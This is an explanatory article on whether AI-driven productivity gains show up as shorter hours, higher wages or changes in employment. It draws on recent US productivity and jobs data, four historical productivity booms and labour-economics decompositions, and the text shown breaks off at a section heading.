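# Will AI productivity gains go to hours, wages or headcount? The evidence and the forecasts

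## What can happen to a productivity gain, and how it is measured

Productivity is the amount of goods and services, adjusted for inflation, that people produce per hour worked. Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise it by taking over some of a worker's tasks or by speeding them up, as electric motors and office computers did. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 10 per cent at a firm where 100 people each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. The firm can now produce the same output in about 3,636 hours. It can keep everyone and cut the week to about 36.4 hours, or keep the 40-hour week and cut the staff to about 91. If it changes neither hours nor staff, it has 10 per cent more to sell. It can also combine these options. With 97 people on a 39-hour week, for example, it would produce about 4 per cent more than before.

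None of this determines what anyone earns. The 91 who stay might get a raise, the owners might keep the savings, or customers might pay less. The question of whether AI gains will go to "hours, wages or headcount" therefore mixes quantities (how much the firm produces, how long each person works and how many people it employs) with income (who gets the money).

### The quantity split

Total output equals productivity, times hours per worker (the average time worked by each employed person), times headcount (the number of people employed). In growth rates the multiplication becomes addition:

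> productivity growth = output growth − growth in hours per worker − growth in headcount

The equation is exact for logarithmic growth rates and close enough for the small yearly percentages in official statistics. It is less accurate for larger changes, which is why a 10 per cent productivity gain lets the firm above cut its hours by 9.1 per cent rather than 10.

This arithmetic holds whatever caused the gain, and it is useful for checking forecasts. Someone who expects productivity to grow by 5 per cent a year and output by 2 per cent has to expect total hours to fall by about 3 per cent a year, through shorter weeks, fewer workers or both. A forecaster who expects the same productivity growth with no fall in hours has to explain why people would buy 5 per cent more every year.

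### The income split

The second account starts from the labour share, the part of output that workers receive as wages and benefits. It equals hourly pay times hours, divided by the value of output. The value of output is its price times its quantity, and quantity divided by hours is productivity, so hourly pay must equal the labour share times the output price times productivity. Dividing both sides by consumer prices gives real hourly pay, that is, wages plus benefits per hour in terms of what they can buy. In growth rates:

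> growth in real hourly pay = productivity growth + growth in the labour share + growth in output prices relative to consumer prices

Growth in the labour share here means the percentage change in the share itself, so a fall from 60 to 57 per cent of output counts as −5 per cent. The last term is needed because businesses also make things that workers do not buy, such as machinery, software and exports. If those get cheaper while rents and groceries get more expensive, an hour's pay buys less even though workers keep the same share of output.

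Some invented numbers for the 100-person firm show how the accounts interact. The firm earns $100 per hour worked after paying its suppliers, or $400,000 a week, and pays $60 of each $100 to its staff. That leaves $160,000 a week for equipment, rent, taxes and profit. After the 10 per cent gain, the firm cuts its staff to 91, holds output and prices steady, and raises pay by 5 per cent to $63 an hour. The weekly pay bill falls to about $229,000 and the remainder grows to about $171,000, so the owners gain as well as the remaining staff. Pass-through, the fraction of a productivity gain that shows up in workers' pay, is one half here, because pay rose by 5 per cent and productivity by 10 per cent. The firm could instead have given the whole gain to its customers by cutting its prices by 9.1 per cent.

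### The latest American figures

The standard US figures for both accounts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release whose revised third-quarter edition appeared on 8 December 2026. It covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households and makes up roughly three quarters of the economy. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, productivity rose 2.4 per cent, output 2.6 per cent and hours worked 0.2 per cent. Hourly pay rose 4.2 per cent before inflation and 0.7 per cent after it.

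Press coverage led with a more dramatic number. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) reported productivity growth of 4.9 per cent, the strongest in six years. That is a single quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Such figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter, so the four-quarter rate is the better guide.

Since 2.6 minus 0.2 is 2.4, practically the whole gain took the form of more output, and total hours barely moved.

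To calculate the income split, we also need the Bureau's figures for unit labour costs, the labour cost of one unit of output, which equal hourly pay divided by productivity. Growth in the labour share equals growth in unit labour costs minus growth in output prices. Consumer price growth is the difference between growth in hourly pay before and after inflation. The table applies these formulas to 2024 and 2025, using data from the preliminary November edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and to the latest four quarters. For those quarters, it combines the revised December data with November's figure of 4.1 per cent for output price growth, so the labour share and relative price entries in the last row are estimates.

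| Growth, per cent | Output | Hours worked | Productivity | Labour share | Output prices relative to consumer prices | Real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Four quarters to Q3 2026 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | about −2.3 | about +0.6 | 0.7 |

Pay lagged productivity in every row, but for different reasons. In 2024 workers kept almost exactly their share of output, and pay lagged because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what businesses produce. In the latest year pay lagged because the labour share fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, even though relative prices moved slightly in workers' favour. As a crude ratio, real pay growth was about 70 per cent of productivity growth in 2024 and about 30 per cent in the latest four quarters. A single year's figures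 are weak evidence, partly because they can be revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) for the second quarter showed real hourly pay down 0.1 per cent over the year, and by November the Bureau had revised that to a rise of 1.1 per cent.

The choice of pay measure also matters. Monthly wage news usually reports average hourly earnings, which exclude benefits and irregular bonuses. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that these earnings grew 3 per cent over the year to November, while inflation was 3.7 per cent, so real pay fell on that measure. Any average measure of pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. For example, if a firm lays off its lowest-paid staff and changes nothing else, its average pay per hour goes up.

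### Separating hours per worker from headcount

The productivity release gives only total hours. To find out whether people are working longer or more people are working, one has to use the monthly jobs report, where the answer is less clear. The October edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) draws on two surveys. One collects payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies and counts jobs. The other covers about 60,000 households and counts working people, including the self-employed and farm workers.

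According to the payroll survey, the average private-sector workweek lengthened from 34.2 hours in October 2025 to 34.4 hours in October 2026, or about 0.6 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Summary table B. Establishment data, seasonally adjusted* shows 34.2 hours for every month from May to October 2025, so the starting month was not unusual. Private headcount rose by about 0.7 per cent, from 135.0 to 136.0 million jobs, on the Bureau's monthly counts. Together, the two increases match the 1.3 per cent rise in total private payroll hours. The American workweek therefore got slightly longer over a year in which output per hour rose, though the change is small and rounding to a tenth of an hour makes it imprecise.

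In the household survey, by contrast, average third-quarter employment fell 0.4 per cent, from 163.4 million in 2025 to 162.7 million in 2026. Some of that fall may be statistical, because the Bureau brings in new population estimates every January, so the two quarters are based on different estimates.

Neither survey reproduces the 0.2 per cent growth in hours from the productivity release, which covers different workers and hours. The release adds the self-employed and unpaid family workers to the payroll data, takes out paid holidays and sick leave, adds off-the-clock work, and excludes nonprofit institutions. Excluding nonprofits may matter a good deal at the moment, because many American hospitals are nonprofits, and the November edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that health care accounted for 30,000 of the 67,000 jobs that employers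 had added in an average month over the previous year. Given these differences, the data support a fairly modest conclusion: headcount changed by less than one per cent, with the direction depending on the survey, and there is no sign of a shorter week.

### Why the totals do not isolate AI

The 2.4 per cent reflects more than AI, so the rest of the table does not show how an AI gain was divided. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists new technology as one of several influences on productivity, alongside capital investment, the use of existing capacity, management, and the effort and skills of the workforce. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics, speaking to Marketplace, attributed the recent rise to heavy business spending on equipment and research, and to workers who changed jobs after the pandemic and have since stayed long enough to get good at them. Some of the equipment is surely for AI,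 but the workers' added experience has nothing to do with it.

Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 per cent a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Recent growth is therefore clearly faster than in the 2010s but close to the long-run average. AI could still be adding a sizeable amount, offset by weakness elsewhere, but nobody can tell from the total.

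The business cycle also affects productivity. Firms tend to keep staff when sales are slack and work them harder when sales recover, so output per hour jumps early in an upswing even without new technology. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at a 4.9 per cent annual rate while hours did not grow. AI, the business cycle or both could explain this.

Slow hiring is just as ambiguous. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggested that the productivity surge could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in a quarter of robust growth. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to high interest rates and inflation. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quoted, argued that employers want to hire but cannot find people. He has some strong evidence, since unemployment fell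 from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent over the year to November, which is hard to reconcile with large job losses from AI. But the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about a million over the same period, and people who stop looking are not counted as unemployed. Employers who are desperate for staff also don't usually let wages fall behind prices. No single explanation seems to fit all the data.

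When fewer immigrants arrive, headcount grows more slowly, and a productivity table shows the same flat hours as it would if machines had replaced people. Lower immigration cannot be the whole explanation here, because the population aged 16 and over still grew by 1.2 million in the year to November. The labour force shrank because the share of that population working or looking for work fell from 62.5 to 61.8 per cent.

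Tariffs and other price shocks distort measures of real pay and the labour share. When importers pass a tariff on to customers, consumer prices rise and real hourly pay falls. Customs duties also count towards the non-labour part of the market value of output, so they lower the measured labour share even though the money goes to the Treasury rather than to owners. Inflation can also outweigh productivity gains for a while. In the second quarter of 2026, productivity grew at a 2.1 per cent annual rate, but real hourly pay fell because consumer prices rose at a rate of about 6 per cent.

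To isolate AI's effect, researchers therefore compare groups instead of looking at totals. Many rank jobs by AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. They then check whether pay or employment changed differently in the more exposed jobs. Forecasters rely on base rates, which are how often or how strongly an outcome occurred in comparable past cases.

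### One firm and the whole economy

Comparisons between jobs or firms can mislead, because what happens to one firm can be a poor guide to what happens to everyone. The same technology can lead one firm to cut jobs and another to hire, depending largely on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. If the 100-person firm passes its whole gain on to customers, its price falls by 9.1 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, its sales rise by about 5 per cent, and at a 40-hour week it needs about 95 people. With an elasticity of 1 it still needs 100, and with an elasticity of 2 it needs 110.

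But some of the growing firm's new customers used to buy from its rivals, which may be laying people off. A study that compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not could therefore find that adopters added jobs even though the industry as a whole lost them. Studies of individual firms can also miss job gains. When a firm cuts its prices, its customers may spend the money they save on restaurants or physiotherapy, and a study of that firm will not count the jobs this spending supports.

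Economists also distinguish two effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The new-task effect, which economists usually call reinstatement, is the rise in demand when new tasks for people appear. The two effects can occur in different parts of the economy. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll counts, the information sector, which includes software publishing and telecommunications, lost 119,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, while private education and health services added 525,000. One sector is therefore a poor guide to total employment, though these figures do not show that AI caused either change.

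Pay gains also spread across firms, because employers compete for the same workers. A factory with no productivity gain may still have to match the wages of employers that have one. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 per cent, yet real hourly pay there rose by 1.7 per cent, more than twice as fast as in nonfarm business as a whole, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Conversely, a firm with a large gain has little reason to share it if its staff have no better offers.

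Productivity statistics can also give odd results when people lose their jobs. In the earlier example, a firm cut its staff from 100 to 91. If the nine who left find work that yields $50 an hour, half of what they used to produce, the original 100 people together produce about 4.6 per cent more than before, and their combined productivity rises by the same percentage. If the nine find no work, the group produces about as much as it did at the start, but its measured productivity rises by 10 per cent, because output per hour worked leaves out people who work no hours.

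## How four past productivity booms were divided

Many forecasts about AI draw on history, usually the early industrial revolution in Britain. Roytburg (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Why your boss loves AI and you hate it* that British pay stagnated for more than 50 years while the new mills produced more than ever, and that the same may be happening again. A post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019), had already drawn the parallel with recent decades in the US.

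Since the British boom, the United States has had three: the electrification of factories in the 1920s, the long expansion of 1947–73, and the information-technology boom of about 1995–2004. This section compares what happened to productivity, real hourly pay, hours per worker, employment and the labour share in all four. The British figures are the weakest and most disputed, so they need the most explanation.

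### Britain, about 1770 to 1840

The economic historian Robert Allen called the British episode "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while the real wage rose by only 12 per cent, a pass-through of about a quarter. On his figures, the real wage did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

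Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital. The new technology needed factories and machines, the growing towns needed houses and streets, and employers could not easily use more labour instead. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, meaning that a 10 per cent change in their relative cost changed the ratio in which firms used them by only 2 per cent. Workers saved almost nothing, so new capital had to be funded from profits and rents. Capital therefore stayed scarce, the profit rate doubled and the labour share fell. The high profits then funded the investment that ended the scarcity, and wages began to rise with productivity.

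Allen simulated this, and the model got the date of the turning point about right. That is decent evidence, since he had fitted it to total output and to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, but not to the shares in between. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mechanism to AI. It assumes that owners of capital keep part of the gains while the economy is slow to add capital, and that the gains go to wages in the long run.

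Economic historians disagree about how bad the pause was. Allen's 12 per cent comes from Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), which estimated the earnings and living costs of manual workers from 1770 to 1870. In Gregory Clark's rival series, real earnings rose by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, which would mean there was no pause. Allen's *Pessimism preserved* (2007) compared the price data behind the two series, built a new index from the better parts of each, and reached a result close to Feinstein's.

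The output figures have since changed too. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that Allen's 46 per cent should have been 39 on Allen's own method, and that newer estimates of national output give 38. Crafts deliberately kept Allen's pessimistic earnings series and measured growth from 1770. By 1840, output per worker had risen by 43.9 per cent and real earnings by 27.1 per cent, so pass-through was about 60 per cent. Pay still lagged output, but by much less than in the version journalists repeat.

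Crafts disagrees with Allen more sharply about the labour share. The share depends on wages relative to output prices, but Allen used the cost of living because annual output prices were not yet available. Output prices and the cost of living diverged because Britain's exports, above all cotton cloth, were getting much cheaper. With 1880 as 100, the price of British exports relative to imports fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840. Foreign customers received part of the gain through lower prices, which the relative-price term in the income split captures.

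With the right prices, Crafts estimates that the labour share fell only from 61.0 per cent in 1770 to 59.2 per cent in 1840. Profits rose from 17.2 to 28.3 per cent of national income, but at the expense of landowners. Allen had anticipated the objection and reported that the labour share also fell in current prices, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. Crafts seems more likely to be right, because the steep decline in Allen's 2009 series is out of line with the other estimates, including a later one by Allen that puts the labour share at 56.6 per cent in 1846.

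All these figures are per worker, and people were probably working more hours a year. In *The Longest Years*, Voth (2001) estimated working time from criminal trials in London and the North of England, where witnesses told the court what they had been doing when they saw the alleged crime. If a third of people are working at a randomly chosen moment, the average working day is eight hours, so the share of witnesses who were working can be used to estimate its length. After correcting for sleep and for the hours of the day in which witnesses were unusually common or rare, Voth estimated 2,576 working hours a year in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830.

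That is a rise of 30 per cent, although Voth gives 23 per cent as the most likely value in his text. Weighting each sector by its share of the labour force gives about 20 per cent. His confidence interval runs from 4 to 55 per cent. The sample for 1830 contains fewer than 200 people, and *Did women have an industrious revolution*, a later study of London, points out that women made up at most 24 per cent of each of his samples.

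Still, the best guess is that hours rose a lot. If they rose by 20 to 30 per cent, then on Crafts's figures output per hour in 1830 was within about 4 per cent of its 1770 level, and real pay per hour was 5 to 12 per cent lower. This calculation is rough because it combines series that cover slightly different years and people. But it suggests that Britain before 1830 had hardly any productivity boom in the modern sense, and that people produced more mainly by working longer. Voth similarly found that consumption per head, adjusted for lost leisure, was essentially unchanged between 1760 and 1830.

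Factory machinery may not be the reason the working year grew longer. In Voth's breakdown, hours rose in farming and in trade and services but not in manufacturing, where they were already long in 1750. The farming estimates rest on 19 to 35 witnesses per period, so this is weak evidence at best.

Productivity grew slowly because even steam, the most famous technology of the age, added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1830, according to Crafts. Its largest contribution came in 1850–70, nearly a century after James Watt's patent of 1769. Meanwhile, population growth accelerated from 0.36 to 1.13 per cent a year. Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries this population growth would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent, so even a small rise in wages looks like a fairly good result. Workers also had little bargaining power, because Parliament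 banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824.

The averages also hide severe losses for some workers. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap and raised the demand for handloom weavers, whose number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then the power loom arrived. The weavers' weekly wage fell from 276 pence in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830, the same as in 1770, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers remained. Over roughly the same period, the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 to 15.4 per cent, but the new work often went to different people from those who had been displaced.

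### American electrification in the 1920s

Electric power took decades to affect productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that electric motors drove only slightly more than half of American factory machinery by the early 1920s. Owners had built their factories around a steam engine that turned long shafts. The large savings came only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work.

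Kendrick's *Productivity Changes in the Economy* (1961), the standard source for this period, found that output per unit of labour grew by 2.2 per cent a year in 1919–29, up from 1.5 per cent in the decade before. Kendrick listed electricity, scientific management, business education, organised research and new limits on immigration among the causes, but said that he could not adequately separate them.

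Workers did well over the decade. Kendrick (1961), in *Productivity, Factor Prices, and Real Incomes*, estimated that real labour income per hour rose by 27.1 per cent and net output per unit of labour by 26.6 per cent. The labour share therefore rose only slightly, from 72.0 to 72.3 per cent.

Kendrick also calculated how the productivity gain itself was divided. He measured the gain as actual output minus what output would have been if labour and capital had grown as they did but become no more productive. It came to $13.6 billion in 1929 prices, of which labour received $11.0 billion, or 81 per cent.

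The result is a bit less impressive when pay is measured by what workers could buy. Kendrick divided pay by the prices of everything the private economy produced, which fell by 7 per cent between 1919 and 1929, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index fell by only about 1 per cent. Adjusted for consumer prices, hourly pay rose by nearly 20 per cent, or 1.8 per cent a year, so pass-through was closer to three quarters than to one.

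Total hours, which Kendrick weighted by pay, grew by 15 per cent. Hours per worker fell slightly, at least in manufacturing, where the average week went from 46.3 hours in 1919 to 44.2 in 1929, according to the Bureau's historical series. The Bureau's payroll counts show about 10.7 million manufacturing jobs in both years, though factories were producing far more by 1929. The growth in jobs must therefore have come from elsewhere, mostly from trade, services and construction.

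Scarce labour is a more plausible reason that pay did well than unions, which lost members through most of the decade. Congress cut immigration sharply in 1921 and 1924, while capital grew by about 2.2 per cent a year and labour by 1.4 per cent. Kendrick found the same relationship from 1899 to 1957: whenever capital per unit of labour was rising, wages rose relative to the price of capital. This is the reverse of Allen's mechanism, because capital was plentiful and workers were scarce.

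### The United States, 1947–73

The postwar boom is the optimists' favourite example. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity in the nonfarm business sector grew by about 2.8 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973, and real hourly pay grew by about 2.6 per cent. The labour share changed little on balance. After 1973 the gap between productivity and pay widened.

Kendrick's figures for the first part of the boom are even more favourable to labour. Between 1948 and 1957 real labour income per hour rose by 41.5 per cent, and the labour share rose from 76.2 to 81.4 per cent. On his accounting, workers received 122 per cent of the productivity gain, which was possible because the real return per unit of capital fell by almost a quarter. Kendrick explains that capital was unusually scarce and profitable just after the war, so starting the calculation in 1948 makes labour's gains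 look larger. His labour share is also higher than the Bureau's, partly because he measures income after depreciation and indirect taxes.

Employment rose from 57 million to 85 million, or about 1.5 per cent a year, while farm employment fell by more than half, from 7.9 million to 3.5 million. That is a larger displacement than most forecasters now expect from AI in the near term. The average working week of non-managerial private-sector employees fell from about 40 hours to 37, mainly because more people worked in shops and services, often part-time. The manufacturing week was still about 40 hours in 1973.

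Several things favoured workers at once. Unemployment averaged a little under 5 per cent, immigration was low, and the generation that started work in the 1950s was small because births had been low in the 1930s. About a third of employees belonged to unions in the mid-1950s. In 1948 and 1950 General Motors and the car workers' union agreed on yearly raises for productivity, plus an adjustment for prices, and other large employers copied the formula. Imports were only about a twentieth of national output, so firms faced less foreign competition.

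The federal government assumed that pay and productivity were linked. According to *National Productivity Trends*, Kendrick's later study of the postwar years, the Council of Economic Advisers used a 3.2 per cent trend in output per hour as a "guidepost" for noninflationary wage increases. Nobody can say how much each of these conditions mattered, because they occurred together and weakened at roughly the same time.

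### The information-technology boom, about 1995–2004

Computers, like electric motors, spread long before they raised productivity much. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, but productivity growth picked up only around 1995, first in making computers and chips and later in industries that used them, such as retail and wholesale trade. From 1995 to 2004, productivity grew by an average of about 3 per cent a year in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data, slightly faster than in 1947–73. Real hourly pay grew by a little under 2 per cent a year.

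That average combines two very different periods. Pay growth was slow in 1996 and 1997, then accelerated as unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent in 1995 to 4.0 per cent in 2000. Employers added more than 14 million jobs in those five years, and the labour share rose. A recession followed in 2001. Productivity kept growing quickly, but real pay growth slowed, the labour share fell back, and payroll employment was no higher in 2004 than in 2000.

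Manufacturing lost about 3 million jobs over those four years. China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, so computers were not the only cause. The slump also inflated the productivity figures for 2002 and 2003, because firms cut staff faster than sales fell.

Hours per worker hardly changed. The average private-sector week shrank from 34.3 to 33.7 hours, and some of that drop reflects the weak labour market at the end of the period. The boom looks good for workers in data up to 2000 but bad for them in data from 2000 onwards.

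### The four booms side by side

The table gives growth in per cent a year unless otherwise noted. Each cell names the source and its main weakness. The Bureau's figures for the two later booms are rounded because its revisions can shift them by one or two tenths of a percentage point.

| | Britain, 1770–1840 | US, 1919–29 | US, 1947–73 | US, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.5 per worker, but near zero per hour to 1830; Crafts and Voth; weak on hours | 2.4; Kendrick; fair, he weights hours by industry pay | About 2.8; Bureau of Labor Statistics; good | About 3; Bureau of Labor Statistics; good, but the recession affects it |
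| Real hourly pay | 0.3 per worker, probably negative per hour to 1830; Crafts and Voth; weak, rival wage series run from 0.2 to 0.6 | 2.4 using output prices, 1.8 using consumer prices; Kendrick and the Bureau; fair | About 2.6; Bureau of Labor Statistics; good, depends on the price index | A little under 2; Bureau of Labor Statistics; fair, stock options inflate some years |
| Hours per worker | Up 20 to 30 per cent in total, 1760–1830; Voth; weak, few witnesses and mostly men | Down about 0.5 in manufacturing; Bureau of Labor Statistics; poor for other sectors | Down about 0.3; Bureau of Labor Statistics; good, excludes managers | Down about 0.2; Bureau of Labor Statistics; good, excludes managers |
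| Employment | Up about 1.1; Crafts; fair, labour input rather than a count of people | Total hours up 1.4, so headcount up somewhat more; Kendrick; fair | Up about 1.5; Bureau of Labor Statistics; good | Up about 1.2; Bureau of Labor Statistics; good, new population estimates add some |
| Labour share | From 61 to 59 per cent in Crafts, from 57 to 49 in Allen; weak, and Clark has it rising | From 72.0 to 72.3 per cent; Kendrick; fair, he imputes the pay of the self-employed | Little net change; Bureau of Labor Statistics; fair, Kendrick has it rising to 1957 | Up until about 2000, then back to its 1995 level or a little below; Bureau of Labor Statistics; fair |

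In all three American booms, most of the productivity gain went into higher output. Shorter hours accounted for roughly a fifth of the gain in the 1920s (if manufacturing was typical), a tenth in 1947–73 and less than a tenth in 1995–2004. The way income was split varied much more from boom to boom.

### Did new tasks replace the automated ones?

The booms differ in too many ways for a table to explain why pay kept up in some and not in others. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) looked for the reason by breaking down the growth of the American wage bill, using data on about 60 industries. The wage bill is everything employers pay in wages and benefits, here adjusted for inflation and divided by population.

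> growth in the wage bill = productivity effect + composition effect + substitution effect + change in task content

The productivity effect is the growth of national output per person. If every industry kept the same labour share and the same size relative to the others, the wage bill would grow at this rate.

The composition effect covers shifts between industries. When spending moves from an industry that pays 70 per cent of its income to workers to one that pays 40 per cent, the wage bill falls relative to output even if neither industry changes its methods.

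The rest is the change in labour shares within industries. Part of it can come from changes in wages relative to the cost of capital, which is called the substitution effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, so firms shift towards capital but not enough to offset a higher wage. If wages, adjusted for labour's growing efficiency, rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital in an industry with a 60 per cent labour share, that share should rise by (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) × 10, or 0.8 per cent.

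If the labour share actually fell by 5 per cent, the unexplained part is −5.8 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret this residual as a change in task content, here meaning that machines took over a larger part of the industry's work. They average the residual over five-year windows in each industry, counting negative averages as displacement and positive ones as new tasks. They then add up the industries to get the two totals for the economy.

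| Per cent a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the wage bill per person | about 2.5 | about 1.3 |
| Productivity effect | about 2.4 | about 1.5 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New-task effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

New tasks offset automation almost exactly in the first four decades, but offset only half of it in the next three. That shortfall of 0.35 per cent a year adds up to about 10 per cent of the wage bill over 30 years.

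The table also shows that growth in the wage bill slowed by about 1.2 percentage points between the two periods. The productivity effect accounts for about 0.9 points of that, and the weaker balance between new and automated tasks for only about a third of a point. On this accounting, slow productivity growth hurt labour demand more than automation did. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI produces large productivity gains or merely replaces people at about the same cost.

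There is good reason to be cautious about the two task effects, because they are residuals and were not observed directly. Anything else that lowers an industry's labour share therefore counts as automation, including weaker unions, firms with more power to raise prices, and changes in how statisticians measure capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their estimates against other data and found more displacement in industries with more robots and more routine jobs, and more new tasks in industries with more new job titles. These findings make their interpretation more believable but don't confirm the exact sizes of the effects.

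They also have to assume that within a five-year period an industry either automates or creates tasks, never both. Banks, for instance, installed cash machines while hiring people for new kinds of work, and the method would record only the difference. It therefore probably understates both automation and task creation. The ratio of one half is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how much the two overlapped in each period.

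Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) acknowledge that these simpler estimates ignore how automation in one industry changes wages and prices in all the others, and they explain how to estimate those economy-wide effects with a full model. The accounting also cannot show what the wage bill would have been without automation, because automation itself causes some of the productivity effect.

The American record may not apply elsewhere either. *Technology Task and wage bill changes in the EU countries* (2022), which applied the same decomposition to Europe, warns that the balance between the forces can differ across periods and countries. The American periods also do not match the booms. The period 1947–87 includes 14 years of mostly weak productivity growth after 1973, and the information-technology boom takes up less than a third of 1987–2017.

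### What base rates the four cases give

The base rates below count outcomes across the four booms, including Britain, even though its output per hour may not have grown before 1830.

| Outcome | How often | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rose | 4 of 4 | The population was growing in every case |
| Hours per worker fell | 3 of 4 | By 0.2 to 0.5 per cent a year |
| Real hourly pay rose at least about three quarters as fast as productivity | 2 of 4 | The 1920s only just qualify if one uses consumer prices |
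| The labour share fell by more than three percentage points | 0 or 1 of 4 | Depends on whether Crafts or Allen is right about Britain |
| Pay trailed productivity for decades | 1 of 4 | Britain again, and Clark's wage series disagrees |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because headcount follows population over long periods. The share of people aged 16 and over with jobs is a better measure. In the United States, that share rose from 56.0 to 57.8 per cent between 1947 and 1973, but fell slightly between 1995 and 2004, from 62.9 to 62.3 per cent.

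People often confuse two delays when they talk about "the lag". The first, from an invention to a productivity boom, was nearly a century for steam, about 40 years for electricity and about 25 years for the microprocessor. The second is the delay from higher productivity to higher pay. In Britain it lasted roughly 60 years, from about 1790, when real earnings began to fall behind output per worker, to 1850, when they had nearly caught up. In the 1920s and after 1947 no such lag shows up in the data, though Kendrick's estimates for selected years could hide a short one. In the 1990s it was about two years.

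The 60-year lag seems a poor default for the United States today because it comes from a country with fast population growth, scarce capital and a ban on unions. The 1990s are probably the closer comparison, and in that decade pay caught up only while unemployment was very low.

Four cases cannot support much more than this. Even if they were independent draws from the same process, a result seen in all four cases would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as low as 40 per cent, and one seen in two would be compatible with anything from 7 to 93 per cent. The cases are not independent, because three of them come from one country within a single century.

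Choosing periods because they were booms also biases the count. Between 1929 and 1937, total hours worked fell by about 13 per cent, because the country was in the Great Depression and millions of people had no job. Yet three of the measures in the table would make this look like an excellent period for workers. According to Kendrick, the combined productivity of labour and capital rose by 14 per cent, real labour income per hour rose by 27 per cent and the labour share rose from 72 to 79 per cent.

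## Whether gains become shorter hours

In the three American booms, shorter hours accounted for between less than a tenth and a fifth of the productivity gain. Economists tend to explain this by workers' preferences, and historians by laws, unions and employers. If preferences determine hours, the working week should gradually shorten as AI makes people richer, but if institutions do, governments, unions or employers would have to act to shorten it.

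### The income effect and the substitution effect

A raise changes how much people want to work in two opposite ways. If someone who works 40 hours a week gets a 10 per cent raise, from $30 to $33 an hour, they can earn their old weekly pay of $1,200 in 36.4 hours. Being richer, they may want more free time. This is the income effect. But an hour off now costs them $33 in lost pay instead of $30, which is a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. If the two effects cancel out, people keep working 40 hours as their pay rises.

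Most macroeconomic models assume that the income and substitution effects of higher wages cancel out, because hours worked per American of working age have shown no trend since 1950. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that the post-war United States is the exception. In a sample of 25 countries, yearly hours per person fell by about 0.46 per cent a year between 1870 and 1998. The paper puts the usual long-run decline at 0.3 to 0.5 per cent a year, so halving working time takes about 175 years. On this view, hours are falling as John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930, but much too slowly to give his grandchildren's generation the 15-hour week he imagined.

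Boppart and Krusell also work out which preferences would make people choose a steady fall in hours while consumption grows steadily. The answer depends on a single number, ν (the Greek letter nu):

> growth in hours = −ν × productivity growth
>
> growth in consumption = (1 − ν) × productivity growth

ν is the fraction of a productivity gain that people take as free time. It is zero in the standard models. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and hours fall by 0.4 per cent, ν is 0.2, so people take a fifth of the gain as time off and the rest as extra consumption. This requires the income effect to be only slightly stronger than the substitution effect.

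The model fits the long-run trend, but that does not prove that preferences caused the trend. The model describes a typical household that can choose its own hours, and most employees can't. The trend also has an exception before 1870. Whaples reports an estimate by the economic historian Robert Margo that yearly hours in the US rose by about 10 per cent over the nineteenth century, when many people were leaving seasonal farm work for year-round jobs.

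### The record since 1870

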